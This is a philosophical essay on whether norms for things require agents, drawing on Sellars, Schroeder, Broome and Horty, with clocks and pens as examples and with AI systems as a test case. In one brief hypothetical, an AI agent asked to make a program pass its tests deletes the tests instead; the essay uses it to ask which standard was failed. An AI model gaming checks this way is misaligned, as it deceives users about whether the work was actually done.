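# Whether AI Systems With Goals Can Fail Norms, and Whether Standards for Things Require Agents

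## Rules for agents and standards for things

A norm is a rule or standard by which people judge something correct or incorrect. Some norms are about what agents, beings that can act for reasons, ought to do. Others are about what state a thing ought to be in or how it ought to behave. The usual example, from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89), is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. If a town clock's chimes strike seven minutes late, whoever looks after the clock ought to repair them. The repairer can take this as an instruction, weigh it against her other jobs and act on it. The chimes can't do any of this, but it still seems true that they ought to strike on time.

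Philosophers disagree about how rules for agents relate to standards for things, and the disagreement now matters in practice. People say that an AI system ought to answer truthfully, or that it ought not to delete a user's files. Such a statement might express a standard for a machine, like the standard for the chimes, or a rule that the machine itself has to follow.

*Language as thought and as communication* (Sellars 1969) distinguishes "ought-to-do's", or rules of action, from "ought-to-be's", or rules of criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes an ought-to-do as fundamentally a conditional command: in circumstances C, do A. *Ought to Believe* (Chrisman 2008) gives the general form of an ought-to-be as "X's ought to be in state φ", where X can be any kind of thing. The bearer of a standard is the thing it applies to, such as the clock in Sellars's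 example. The duty-holder is the agent, if any, who ought to ensure that the bearer meets the standard. Sellars held that ought-to-be's imply ought-to-do's, so that a standard for a clock implies a duty for somebody, but the strength of that link is disputed.

### Control and concepts

An ought-to-do presupposes control. It makes sense to tell the repairer to fix the clock's chimes because she can set about fixing them. An ought-to-be does not presuppose that its bearer has any control. Chrisman, who builds on Sellars but states this difference in his own words, gives the clock as an example, along with a doctor's remark that a patient ought to have lower blood pressure.

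Whether a norm is an ought-to-be depends on the type of thing it requires, not on whether a particular subject can currently comply. A kleptomaniac cannot stop herself from stealing, but she still ought not to steal, and the rule does not become an ought-to-be, because stealing is an action that people in general can do or refrain from doing. Nobody has that kind of control over blood pressure. A patient can eat less salt and take his pills, but he cannot simply lower his blood pressure as he might lower his arm. On Chrisman's account, having a certain blood pressure is a way of being rather than an action.

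The other difference is that an ought-to-do applies only to a subject with the concepts needed to follow it, since following a rule takes some understanding of it, while an ought-to-be applies regardless. Chrisman attributes this distinction to Sellars, and it solves a puzzle about how anyone learns to talk. Suppose a child learned the word "red" by following the rule "say 'this is red' in response to red objects in sunlight". She would already need the concepts of red, object, sunlight and saying something, and a child with all of those would have little need for the lesson. Sellars instead treated the rule as an ought-to-be. Speakers of English ought to be disposed to respond to red things in that way, and the child's parents, who do have the concepts, ought to bring her to respond that way too.

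The same standard still applies to adults. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, explains that for Sellars a speaker who sees a red apple ought to respond with the thought that it is red. The apple prompts the thought without any inference, and years of correction by other speakers have made the response reliable. Similarly, "One ought not to use unattached participles" seems true even of people who don't know what a participle is. Sellars, as Chrisman reads him, would say that in their case it is a standard for how they are disposed to speak. As an instruction, it applies only to people who could understand it.

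According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a rule in the full sense requires knowing the rule, recognizing that the circumstances call for it, and having a motive to act on it. The encyclopedia then describes a dog that comes when its master calls. It ought to be the case that dogs do this, but no dog obeys that rule in the full sense. The rule still helps to explain why the dog comes, through the reasoning of its master, who reasoned that the dog ought to come, that it would come only with training, and that he therefore ought to train it.

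This leaves room for a middle case between accident and obedience. Something conforms to a norm if it behaves as the norm requires, for whatever reason, and follows the norm if it behaves that way because it grasps the norm. The dog conforms because somebody else followed a norm. Sellars (1974) described this relation in *Meaning as Functional Classification*: "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." He was writing about children, who in time learn to criticize other speakers and themselves, and so become trainers. He also noted that a pattern of behavior can arise without a trainer, as when natural selection produced the so-called language of bees.

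### Standards for people

People are subject to ought-to-be's as well as ought-to-do's. The patient's blood pressure is one example, and grief is a stronger one. Sellars wrote in 1974 that sorrow for someone in mourning can be correct or incorrect, although feeling sorrow is not an action. A man who feels nothing at a close friend's funeral may fall short of a standard, but telling him to decide to be sad would be useless.

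Belief is the case that philosophers have argued about most. A woman who is offered a large reward for raising her hand can raise it, but if she is offered the same reward for believing that the United States is still a British colony, she cannot believe it. She might undergo some treatment that would leave her with the belief, but undergoing a treatment is different from believing. Yet many statements about what people ought to believe look true, such as that a person who is reading ought to believe that she is reading. Anyone who thinks that "ought" implies "can" seems forced to give up one of these observations.

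Some epistemologists, including Sharon Ryan and Matthias Steup, reply that belief is under voluntary control because people change their minds when they get new evidence. Chrisman answers with a distinction from Pamela Hieronymi. Evidence bears on whether a proposition is true, while a reward bears only on whether believing it would be worthwhile. People choose actions for reasons of the second kind, but beliefs do not respond to those reasons in that way, so responsiveness to evidence falls short of the control that an action involves. Chrisman instead classes "ought to believe" with "ought" statements about chimes. It states how a believer should be, and it can be true of her even if she cannot choose the belief. It can also be true of small children and even some animals, although they lack the concepts needed to follow a rule about judging.

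This solution requires accepting that believers, though they may be agents, do not exercise their agency in believing what they believe. Some readers will reject that. But the basic distinction does not depend on whether they accept it, since the examples of grief and blood pressure are enough to make the point about people.

Sellars went further, holding that perceiving, inferring and willing never become cases of obeying ought-to-do's, even in competent adults. In his example, Jones passes from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that if he is entitled to the first sentence he is entitled to the second, and that he is entitled to the first, so he states both. They say the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones has inferred the second from the first. Smith has reasoned practically about what he may say. If Sellars is right, an agent's deliberate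 actions rest on a great deal of thinking that meets standards without obeying rules. To show on these grounds that a system is not an agent, a critic would therefore have to show that everything it does, and not just much of it, is conformity of this kind.

### Moore, von Wright and Castañeda

The distinction is older than Sellars's names for it. In "The Nature of Moral Philosophy" (1922), G. E. Moore separated rules of duty, which concern what people do, from ideal rules, which concern what they feel. The commandment against stealing is a rule of duty, but the one against coveting is an ideal rule because people cannot stop coveting just by deciding to. Moore's distinction therefore relies on something close to the mark of control, though he used it only to sort moral rules for human beings and did not apply it to things such as clocks.

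In *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright also wrote of ideal rules, which he tied to what makes something good of its kind. A soldier ought to be brave, for example, because brave soldiers are good soldiers. This makes the idea easier to apply to artifacts, since we can similarly ask what makes a clock good. Héctor-Neri Castañeda focused on agents. In "On the Semantics of the Ought-to-Do" (1970), published a year after Sellars's paper, he argued that the ought that concerns agents and their actions must be treated separately from the ought that concerns states of affairs.

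### Agents, goals and failures

Accounts differ on what acting for reasons requires, and Sellars's is demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, persons in what he called the manifest image, the everyday picture of the world, think and act within a framework that lets others criticize or support what they do, while mere things behave in accord with laws or perhaps habits. O'Shea (2017), in *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars*, describes an awkward case in between that Sellars found in Kant. This is a thinking mechanism, a mind that uses concepts, but only in response to outside challenges and only by realizing dispositions it already has. Kant defined a thing as that to which nothing can be imputed, so the mechanism might count as a thing even though it thinks. Sellars discussed this possibility in an address on Kant's view of the self, but it applies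 more generally, so showing that a system thinks would not be enough to show that it is an agent who can answer for what it does.

Being goal-directed requires much less. A goal-directed system is one whose behavior tends toward some outcome and adjusts when conditions change. A thermostat set to 20 degrees qualifies because it switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. A chess program also qualifies, since it searches through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that scores best, whatever its opponent plays. A more recent example is the language-model agent, which combines a language model, a program that produces text, with software that connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out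 and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. If the system's first repair to a faulty program does not work, it will usually try another. Engineers call these systems "agents", but the name does not establish whether they act for reasons.

A failure is a departure from a standard that applies to the thing, so many disappointments are not failures. If the owner sets a thermostat to 16 degrees and the room stays at 16, the thermostat has not failed, even if a guest is cold. It has failed if the dial is set to 20 and the sensor has drifted. A chess program that moves a rook diagonally has also failed. The case is less clear for a program that plays legally and loses to a stronger opponent. Its owner may have wanted it to win, but an owner's wish is not obviously a standard for the program. On the other hand, the program's play was directed at winning and fell short.

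Language-model agents are a harder case still. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The user will say that the agent failed, and she may well be right, but she has to say which standard it failed to meet. That standard could be her typed request, her evident purpose, the developer's intentions, or whatever the training process rewarded.

Developers train such a model in stages. The model is a network with billions or more of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve a score, the training objective. The first objective is prediction. The network receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and incurs a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss,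 and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a reward, a number that may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict their ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers also describe in prose how they intend the model to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In training, such a document affects the parameters only through the texts, ratings and rewards that developers prepare with it in mind, so a model can receive a high reward for behavior that the document forbids.

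### Three questions about bearers, duties and goals

Ought-to-do's apply only to agents, almost by definition. The chimes example suggests that ought-to-be's can also apply to things that are not agents, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is contentious, even within the everyday picture, how and why normative concepts apply to mere things.

Must some agent have a duty whenever a thing ought to be a certain way? Sellars thought that talk of any kind of rule would be empty unless there were agents who recognized rules and acted on them. But a clock can run slow in a house where nobody is obliged to fix it, and it is not clear that the lack of an obligation makes the clock any less wrong.

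Is having a goal enough to make a system subject to norms? A thermostat and a chess program each steer toward an outcome and can miss it. If having a goal is enough to set a standard, a miss is a failure regardless of who built the system or what they wanted from it. If not, the standard has to come from somewhere else, and without it a miss is only a difference between the outcome the system was steering toward and the one it reached.

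## How to tell which kind of "ought" a sentence states

"The chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour", "the repairer ought to fix the chimes" and "the rain ought to stop by noon" have the same surface grammar, but the last states no norm. We can sort most sentences of this kind by asking whether the speaker is making a prediction, whether she is only saying what would be nice, and, if she is doing neither, whether the sentence requires an act of its subject. It states an ought-to-do only if the answer to the third question is yes.

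### Predictions and wishes

"It ought to rain tonight" means roughly that it probably will. Linguists call this the epistemic "ought", because it depends on what the speaker knows. *One ought too many* (Finlay and Snedegar 2014) gives the example "The sky ought to get dark soon". The simplest test is to replace "ought to" with "will probably". If the meaning stays the same, the sentence is a prediction. If it then doesn't rain, the speaker was mistaken, but nothing is wrong with the weather.

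The test can mislead with sentences about machines. "The clock ought to strike at three" might be a forecast from someone who has listened to the clock all week, or it might state a standard. It helps to ask what the speaker would do if she learned the clock was broken. She would withdraw a forecast, but she could still assert a standard.

Wishes are harder to separate from standards. A guest with a train to catch may say that the party ought to start early. She means that an early start would be better, at least for her, not that she expects one, and the party doesn't fall short of any standard if it starts at nine. But when someone holding the agenda says that the meeting ought to start at noon, they are stating a standard. If the meeting begins at ten past, it has departed from its schedule, whether or not anybody minds.

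One test is to ask what requires the thing in question. Broome, in *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?*, recommends that philosophers write "morality requires" instead of "morally ought". He wants to reserve "ought" for the verdict that settles what to do, but the replacement is useful here too. The agenda requires that the meeting start at noon, while only the guest's preference calls for an early party. The distinction is not sharp. "There ought to be less suffering in the world" usually expresses a wish, but somebody might hold that morality requires it.

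### Whether the sentence requires an act

An "ought" sentence about a person may not require her to do anything, even if it is neither a prediction nor a wish. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, illustrates this with the case of Luckless Larry, who has lost his parents, siblings, wife, job and health insurance, and has just learned that he has kidney disease. He deserves some good luck if anyone does, so it seems true that Larry ought to win the lottery. But if Larry asks a friend what he ought to do, "win the lottery" doesn't answer his question, even though "Larry ought to win the lottery" seems to be a true sentence about what he ought to do.

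Schroeder calls the "ought" that is true of Larry evaluative, and the "ought" Larry was asking about deliberative. The deliberative "ought" is suitable for advice and settles what to do. If a person deliberatively ought to do something, she must be able to do it, and others may fairly criticize her if she doesn't. The claim that she ought to do it is also close to a claim about obligation. None of this applies to the claim that Larry ought to win the jackpot.

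Schroeder's terms do not quite match the distinction between ought-to-be's and ought-to-do's. His evaluative "ought" covers wishes as well as standards for things. His deliberative "ought" is narrower than an ought-to-do, because a rule can require an act without settling what to do. Broome mentions the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, under which the master of a ship that meets another head-on ought to turn to starboard. This is clearly a rule of action, but a master who knows it could still ask whether, all things considered, he ought to follow it. Because of cases like the kleptomaniac's, the requirement of ability should be that subjects of that sort can do the thing or refrain from it.

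Schroeder adds linguistic tests that compare "ought" with "seems" and "wants". "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" mean the same thing. "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill" do not, because the subject of "wants" is the one who has the desire. "Ought" can work either way. A viewer of a film in which Bill and Lucy never meet but are obviously made for each other could say that Bill ought to kiss Lucy or that Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill, and mean the same thing. But "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can also be advice to Bill, and on Schroeder's account "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" cannot be advice to him.

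The other tests concern which subjects a verb can take. "There seemed to be world peace" is good English, but "there wanted to be world peace" is not, because "there" doesn't refer to anything that could want something. "There ought to be world peace" is also good English, though it isn't an instruction to anyone in particular. Similarly, the idiom "all hell broke loose" can be used with "seemed to" and perhaps with "ought to", but not with "wanted to". Finally, "wants" needs a subject with a mind, while "seems" can also take a subject such as a meeting or a theorem. Schroeder infers that "ought" can take any subject, but that it has a deliberative reading only when the subject is an agent or a suitable recipient of advice.

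These tests can rule out an ought-to-do, but they cannot establish one. A sentence that begins "there ought to be" does not state an ought-to-do. A sentence with a person as its subject might state one, but it might also be like the sentence about Larry. To find out, we can rewrite it as "it ought to be that ..." and check whether it has lost any of its meaning. "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" keeps everything that was true in the original, but "it ought to be that Bill kisses Lucy" is no longer advice to Bill.

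### How deontic logic loses the distinction

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of a book by the logician John Horty, explains that most systems after von Wright's early work tried to assimilate what agents ought to do to what ought to be the case. They treat "ought" as an operator, O, which attaches to a whole proposition. The usual account of its meaning uses possible worlds, complete ways things might be:

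O(*p*) holds at a world *w* just in case *p* holds in each of the worlds that count as ideal relative to *w*.

Let *c* stand for "the clock strikes on the hour" and *r* for "the repairer fixes the clock". The claims about the clock and the repairer become O(*c*) and O(*r*). Each means that something is true in all the ideal worlds. O(*r*) doesn't mark the repairer as the one who has to act; she appears in *r* just as the clock appears in *c*.

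Linguists have a more flexible version of this account, largely due to Angelika Kratzer. The context of a conversation supplies a set of worlds, such as those compatible with the present circumstances, and a ranking of them. "Ought *p*" is true if *p* holds in all the top-ranked worlds. In Broome's example, a cashier has just handed you a receipt and the worlds are ranked by politeness. You thank her in all the best worlds, so you ought to thank her. Ranking the worlds by likelihood instead gives the predictive "ought". The theory is attractive because one rule covers so many uses, but by itself it distinguishes the clock from the repairer no better than the less flexible version does.

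This matters when two people's duties conflict. Schroeder borrows a case from Broome in which Father Murphy's job is to baptize everyone in the parish who needs it, including Colleen, but Colleen would do better to have Father O'Grady, the holiest available priest. Plausibly, Father Murphy ought to baptize Colleen, and she ought to see to it that Father O'Grady does so instead. If *m* is "Father Murphy baptizes Colleen", the simple translation gives O(*m*) and O(not-*m*), so *m* would have to be both true and false in every ideal world, even though it isn't so strange for two people to have duties that they can't both fulfill.

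This account also has trouble with consequences, because it implies that whatever holds in all the ideal worlds ought to be the case. If an asteroid destroys the Earth, you will not repay your debts, so there is no such asteroid in any world where you repay them. "It ought to be that no asteroid destroys the Earth" sounds fine, but Broome denies that you, the debtor, therefore ought to stop the asteroid.

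### Seeing to it, and the gambling case

An obvious fix is to put the agent's action inside the operator. Logicians write [*α* stit: *p*] for "agent *α* sees to it that *p*", and translate "*α* ought to see to it that *p*" as O[*α* stit: *p*], or "it ought to be that *α* sees to it that *p*". This approach replaces worlds with histories, the different courses that events could take from a given moment. An agent's choice narrows the possible histories, and she sees to it that *p* when her choice guarantees *p*. Each history has a value, and the best histories replace the ideal worlds.

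The repair gives the answers one would want in cases like Larry's. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from the Ruhr University Bochum, uses the example "Albert ought to win the medal". If Albert performs as well as he can, the result is worth 8 if he wins and 5 if he doesn't. If he performs less well, it is worth 2. In the best history he wins, so it ought to be that he wins. But none of his choices guarantees a win, so it is false that it ought to be that he *sees to it* that he wins. He can guarantee a good performance, and he does so in the best history, so it ought to be that he sees to it that he performs well.

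Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, nevertheless argues that the repair fails, using a gamble. An agent has 5 dollars. She can keep them, or she can stake them on the toss of a coin and end up with either 10 dollars or nothing. There are therefore three histories:

| Choice | What happens | Dollars at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | No toss | 5 |
| Gamble | She wins | 10 |
| Gamble | She loses | 0 |

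Suppose a history's value is the number of dollars she has at the end. The best history is then the one in which she gambles and wins, and in that history she sees to it that she gambles. The operator depends only on the best histories, and this is the only one, so O[*α* stit: *she gambles*] is true. The repair therefore implies that she ought to gamble.

But it does not follow that she ought to gamble. She can choose whether to gamble, but not whether she wins. With a fair coin, gambling returns 5 dollars on average, the same as keeping the money. Bartha points out that the formula's conclusion does not depend on the odds. If her chance of winning were one in a thousand, gambling would be worth one cent on average. The best history would still be the one in which she wins, so the formula would still imply that she ought to gamble.

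The case shows that an ought-to-be can include an act without being an ought-to-do. "It ought to be that she gambles" can be true because the best outcome includes her gambling, just as "Larry ought to win" can be true because the best outcome includes his winning. Whether an agent ought to do something depends on the choice the agent faces, including the ways it could turn out badly.

Horty's own solution, from his earlier *Agency and obligation* (1996), compares choices by dominance. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Roughly, an agent ought to see to it that *p* if every available action that fails to guarantee *p* is dominated by one that does guarantee it. Keeping the money does not guarantee that she gambles, and gambling does not dominate it, since gambling can yield 0, which is less than the 5 she would keep. So it is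 false that she ought to gamble. Keeping the money does not dominate gambling either, since gambling can yield 10, so it is also false that she ought to keep the money, and she may do either.

This gives the right answer for a fair coin, but dominance doesn't depend on probability. If she had 999 chances in a thousand of winning, gambling would be worth 9.99 dollars on average, and many people would say that she ought to take the bet, but Horty's rule would still permit her to refuse. Bartha raises a different objection, about whose good the numbers measure. If the bookmaker's winnings and losses count equally with the agent's, every outcome has the same total value and the example no longer works. He suggests instead a decision about research that might bring everyone cheap energy or might end in nuclear disaster. The best outcome for everyone still involves taking the risk, but it doesn't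 follow that anyone ought to take it.

### One sense of "ought" or two

Horty's argument is about logic and doesn't settle what the English word "ought" means. On the two-sense view, "ought" has one meaning that applies to states of affairs and another that relates an agent to something she can do. In 1971, Lloyd Humberstone discussed one reason for this view, which is that "ought" implies "can" for what people ought to do but not for what ought to be. Schroeder defends the view at length. He predicts that the deliberative reading will be present when the agent is the subject of "ought" and absent otherwise, and he finds this pattern with Bill and Lucy.

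He also uses that pattern against the "sees to it" repair. Someone who wants only one sense of "ought" could say that "Larry ought to win the lottery" is ambiguous because "Larry wins the lottery" might describe either something Larry does or something that happens to him. But then "it ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" should be ambiguous in the same way, and it isn't. The proposal also wouldn't explain why the two "ought" sentences about kissing have different readings. Bill does the kissing in both "Bill kisses Lucy" and "Lucy is kissed by Bill", so if the agency were inside the proposition, the readings should be the same.

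The two-sense view has difficulties too. Words for "must", "may" and "ought" have a similar range of uses in many languages, which would be a strange coincidence if the uses had nothing in common. The grammar also fits the view poorly. Broome notes that "ought" is an auxiliary verb like "may", since people say "Julia ought not to catch the flight" and not "Julia did not ought to catch the flight". An auxiliary in effect modifies the whole sentence, which makes "ought" more like an operator on propositions than like "wants". Schroeder also has to stretch "action" to cover believing something and being saddened by events, because people say that Max ought to do these things too. Chrisman would class "Max ought to believe it" as an ought-to-be.

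Finlay and Snedegar argue that "ought" has a single sense, which always applies to a proposition and compares it with a set of relevant alternatives. If the alternatives are different people's winning the lottery, Larry's winning ranks highest, but if they are the things Larry could choose to do this afternoon, his winning is not among them and can't answer his question about what to do. On their view, the ambiguity comes from which alternatives are relevant.

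The kissing case is harder for this view to explain. "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" brings to mind the other things Bill might do, while "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" brings to mind what else might happen to Lucy. But suppose two friends have been discussing Bill's options, and one of them says "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill". If context supplies the alternatives, the sentence should then work as advice for Bill. Schroeder would deny that it can. Finlay and Snedegar need to hold that the sentence's grammar limits which alternatives are relevant, or show that the sentence can be read as advice after all. Schroeder himself says that some people find intuitions about these sentences subtle, so I would not rely too heavily on this example alone.

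Chrisman takes an intermediate position. The review of his book on "ought" in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a division between agentive claims, about what a particular agent ought to do, and nonagentive claims, about what ought to be the case, but he gives a single rule for the word. In *Metanormative Theory and the Meaning of Deontic Modals*, he lets "ought" apply either to a proposition or to the sort of content that an imperative has. "Bill, kiss Lucy!" and "Lucy, be kissed by Bill!" are different instructions, so the matching "ought" sentences can differ in truth even though "ought" means the same in both. A drawback is that the theory needs an account of what imperatives mean, which philosophers also disagree about. Bronfman and Dowell argue in *The Language of Reasons and Ought* (2014) that a theory in Kratzer's style can meet Schroeder's challenge.

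Broome accepts that the meaning of the everyday word "ought" shifts with context, but thinks philosophers should concentrate on one central meaning, the "ought" that a rational person acts on. At a cheese tasting, you might hear that you ought to try a cheese because you would love it, and that you ought not to because of your health. You can then ask whether, given both facts, you ought to try it. That question uses the central "ought", which Broome writes as a relation between a person and a proposition, "she ought that *p*". He holds that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, provided they also believe the matter is up to them. Because this condition is separate from the "ought" itself, an "ought" can belong to someone and concern something outside her control.

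Schroeder objects that such a relation is too permissive. If you can stand in it to the proposition that you exercise daily, it should make sense to ask whether you stand in it to the proposition that I exercise daily. But Schroeder can't make sense of "you ought that I exercise daily" unless it means that you ought to get me to exercise, which is again something for you to do. Broome replies that the phrase seems senseless only because it is ungrammatical. But "Jon hopes Mary to get rich" is also ungrammatical, yet its meaning is clear, so bad grammar does not seem to be the whole explanation.

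On any of these views, "Larry ought to win the lottery" can be true but useless as advice to Larry. The views differ on whether the difference between kinds of "ought" lies in the word, in what it applies to, or in the alternatives being compared. A reader can therefore sort sentences without settling that dispute.

### Six sentences sorted

When someone looks at her watch and says "The clock ought to strike any minute now", she is making a prediction. "Will probably" can replace "ought to" without changing the meaning, and she would take the remark back if she learned that the clock had stopped.

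"The clock ought to strike on the hour" states an ought-to-be. It can still be true when we know the clock has stopped, so it isn't a prediction. It is also more than a wish, because a clock that strikes at seven minutes past the hour has something wrong with it. It isn't an ought-to-do, because nobody could give it to the clock as advice.

A doctor who gave a patient a drug an hour ago might say, "Her heart ought to be beating more slowly by now." She may mean that she expected the drug to have worked, or that the heart is beating too fast for a patient at rest, which is a standard for the heart. Both could be true, and the sentence does not show which she means. It would help to ask whether she would still say it if she had known from the start that the drug was useless.

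The subject of "The heart ought to be restarted at once" is the heart, and by Schroeder's passive test the sentence states what ought to happen to it. A surgeon who hears the sentence will probably act, because it sounds like an order, but she has to infer that she ought to restart the heart. The sentence could still be true if no surgeon were within reach.

"The AI assistant ought to reply within two seconds" may be an engineer's estimate from recent measurements or a requirement in a contract. If the reply takes five seconds, the estimate was wrong in the first case, and the system failed to meet the requirement in the second. The contract may also require the supplier to fix the delay, but that is a separate claim about the supplier.

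"The assistant ought to refuse" has the most readings. Suppose a user is about to ask for instructions for making a poison. A tester who says this after trying a hundred similar requests may be predicting a refusal, while a worried onlooker may only be hoping for one. A developer may be stating a standard for the system's behavior, so that giving the instructions would be a failure, just as the clock's striking late is. Or the speaker may mean that the assistant itself is under a rule and would be open to criticism for breaking it.

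The sentence's grammar doesn't settle whether it states a standard or a rule. "Refuse" is a verb for something that agents do, and people can say that the assistant "wants" something, but they also say that a car wants to pull to the left. On Schroeder's account, the sentence has a deliberative reading only if the assistant is an agent or a suitable recipient of advice, which depends on what the assistant is.

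## What sets the standard for a clock or other artifact

If a clock ought to strike on the hour, something must make that the standard. The standard for an artifact could come from what its designer intended, what people use it for, what kind of thing it is, or any technical norm a standards body has published. These usually agree, so we don't need to choose between them to judge that a stopped clock falls short.

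### Design, use, kind and published norms

Philosophers of technology mostly favor the view that design sets the standard for an artifact. Franssen writes in *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* that it is quite commonly accepted that design determines an artifact's function, but controversial whether use can also do so. In his example, a nutcracker and a rock may both be good for cracking a particular nut, but only the nutcracker is a good nutcracker, because somebody designed it for that job.

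The strongest case for design as the standard comes from failures. In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen imagines failing to open a tin of paint with a Phillips screwdriver because he can't get the end under the lid. The screwdriver isn't a malfunctioning tin opener, because it was never a tin opener. If wanting to use a thing for some purpose were enough, a sugar cube that failed to fly him from Amsterdam to Dublin would be a malfunctioning airplane. Design can even outweigh performance. Many early jet engines were still jet engines even though they exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition.

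Only the designer's intentions about what the clock should do set the standard for it, though. If she also hoped that the clock would make her rich and it sold badly, the clock hasn't malfunctioned.

Use may still help set the standard. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that a telephone that makes a bad doorstop is not malfunctioning, because its designer did not intend that use and common usage does not sanction it. This seems to leave open that a use could become common enough to set its own standard. *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (Scheele 2006) points out that social customs also govern how people use artifacts, but those customs are norms of conduct for users, not standards for the artifact.

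Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Normativity* (2008) starts from what would make a thing defective. In a summary for MIT News by Richard Holton, who planned a conference on the book, a toaster that didn't toast would be defective, and so would an umbrella that didn't keep you dry. On Thomson's view, an object ought to do whatever it would be defective for not doing. She applied this to human beings as well.

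What counts as a defect depends on the kind of thing, and an artifact belongs to several kinds at once. Floridi and his coauthors mention a model of ballpoint pen that writes very poorly on most paper. Each pen writes as well as expected for that model, but badly for a pen. Franssen describes a good knife that is too sharp to work well for opening the pages of an uncut book.

A published norm is more exact. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen, 2006) gives the example of A4 paper, which ought to measure 210 by 297 millimeters. A sheet 205 millimeters wide fails to meet that norm, even if it is good to write on. But the norm applies only to sheets that are supposed to be A4, so it relies on a prior decision about what kind of sheet each one is. A standards body can also change its numbers, so a product that met the norm last year may fail it this year without having changed.

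### A clock set ten minutes fast

Suppose Anna is often late for her bus, so she sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast. The manufacturer sold the clock under a published norm that allows it to gain up to 6 seconds or lose up to 4 seconds a day. Anna's clock gains 2 seconds a day. After thirty days it has gained another minute and is 11 minutes fast, but it still meets the norm, because the norm limits how quickly the clock drifts, not how far its hands are from the correct time.

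Her neighbor Ben has the same model and also sets it ten minutes fast. His clock loses 20 seconds a day, five times the permitted loss. After thirty days it has lost the ten minutes he added, so it shows the correct time and Ben misses his bus.

| Standard | Anna's clock after 30 days (11 minutes fast) | Ben's clock after 30 days (correct time) |
|---|---|---|
| Published limit on drift | Meets it | Fails |
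| Owner's use: about ten minutes fast | Meets it, roughly | Fails |
| Designer's intention: to run steadily from wherever the owner sets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Kind: a clock ought to be free of defects | Meets it | Fails |
| Kind: a clock ought to show the correct time | Fails | Meets it |

Judging the clock by its kind leads to conflicting results. If a clock is a thing for telling the time, as philosophers often define it, then Anna's clock is wrong. But a repairer would find nothing to fix, so by Thomson's test nothing seems to be wrong with it. The designer's intention is also less clear than it looks in the table. She presumably wanted people to be able to read the correct time, but she also gave them a way to move the hands.

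Gideon Rosen raised a similar difficulty for Thomson at the MIT conference. Suppose a warning light comes on because a car's ignition system is faulty. The light ought to be on in one sense, since the system is faulty, but off in another, since the system ought not to be faulty. Similarly, given how Anna set her clock, it ought to show 8:10 at 8:00, and if it jumped back to the correct time by itself, it would need repair. But a guest who relies on it could truthfully say that it ought to show 8:00. Rosen concluded that there is more to "ought" than Thomson allows. Thomson did recognize several meanings of the word, though, so she might have accepted the example without giving up her account of defects.

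Most of the disagreement disappears if we say which part of the clock we are judging. The clock's design and kind require its mechanism to run steadily, and the published norm quantifies "steadily". The owner decides where the hands should be set, because the design leaves that to her. But her authority is limited. If Anna used the clock to prop a window open and the window fell shut, she would have no grounds for saying the clock had failed.

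### Whether these standards are norms at all

According to Vaesen, normative realists deny that standards for artifacts are norms. They explain normativity by reasons, which they take to be facts largely independent of human psychology. Vaesen presents Joseph Raz as holding that a norm gives people a reason to act and excludes acting on competing reasons. For example, "Obey your superior" gives a soldier a reason to obey and rules out acting on his other reasons. On this view, every norm needs subjects who are required to act, and a knife can't be such a subject.

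Jonathan Dancy thinks that facts favor actions, some more strongly than others, and that any reason can be outweighed. Even a superior's order can be outweighed, since the superior might be drunk or might order something despicable. But Dancy confines normativity to reasons for people. Vaesen, relying partly on personal communication, reports that Dancy does not consider "a knife ought to be sharp" a normative claim unless it favors some further action, such as an engineer making sharp knives.

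It is unclear how much this denial excludes. Raz's general formula covers anything that is, provides or is "otherwise related to" reasons, and a knife's sharpness is related to the reasons of anyone who wants to cut something. Laitinen distinguishes several senses of "normativity" and asks whether ought-to-be rules are normative in the core sense of giving agents good reasons. Everyone in this dispute can accept that a blunt knife is a bad knife. They disagree about whether its bluntness is a failure in its own right or matters only because of what it gives people reason to do.

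### The pen, the battery and the old car

Vaesen expects a realist to explain away standards for artifacts in one of two ways. The realist might say that "the pen ought to write" only expresses an expectation, or that it is really a claim about what the pen's designer ought to have done. Vaesen uses the pen and the battery to argue against the first explanation, and the old car to argue against the second.

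If I drop a pen, I expect it to fall, and I might say that it ought to fall. If it stayed in the air, I wouldn't call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer. But if I try to write with it and no ink comes out, I may well call it a bad pen and complain. Vaesen infers that "the pen ought to release ink" is more than a prediction, because it supports a judgment of the pen.

We can say that a new pen malfunctions if its ball is stuck, but this seems less apt if the pen has simply run out of ink. Franssen thinks it odd to say that a disposable lighter malfunctions once its reservoir is empty, since everybody understood from the start that it would run out. The same seems true of a pen that has written all the pages its ink allowed. I have no complaint against such a pen, even though it is now useless.

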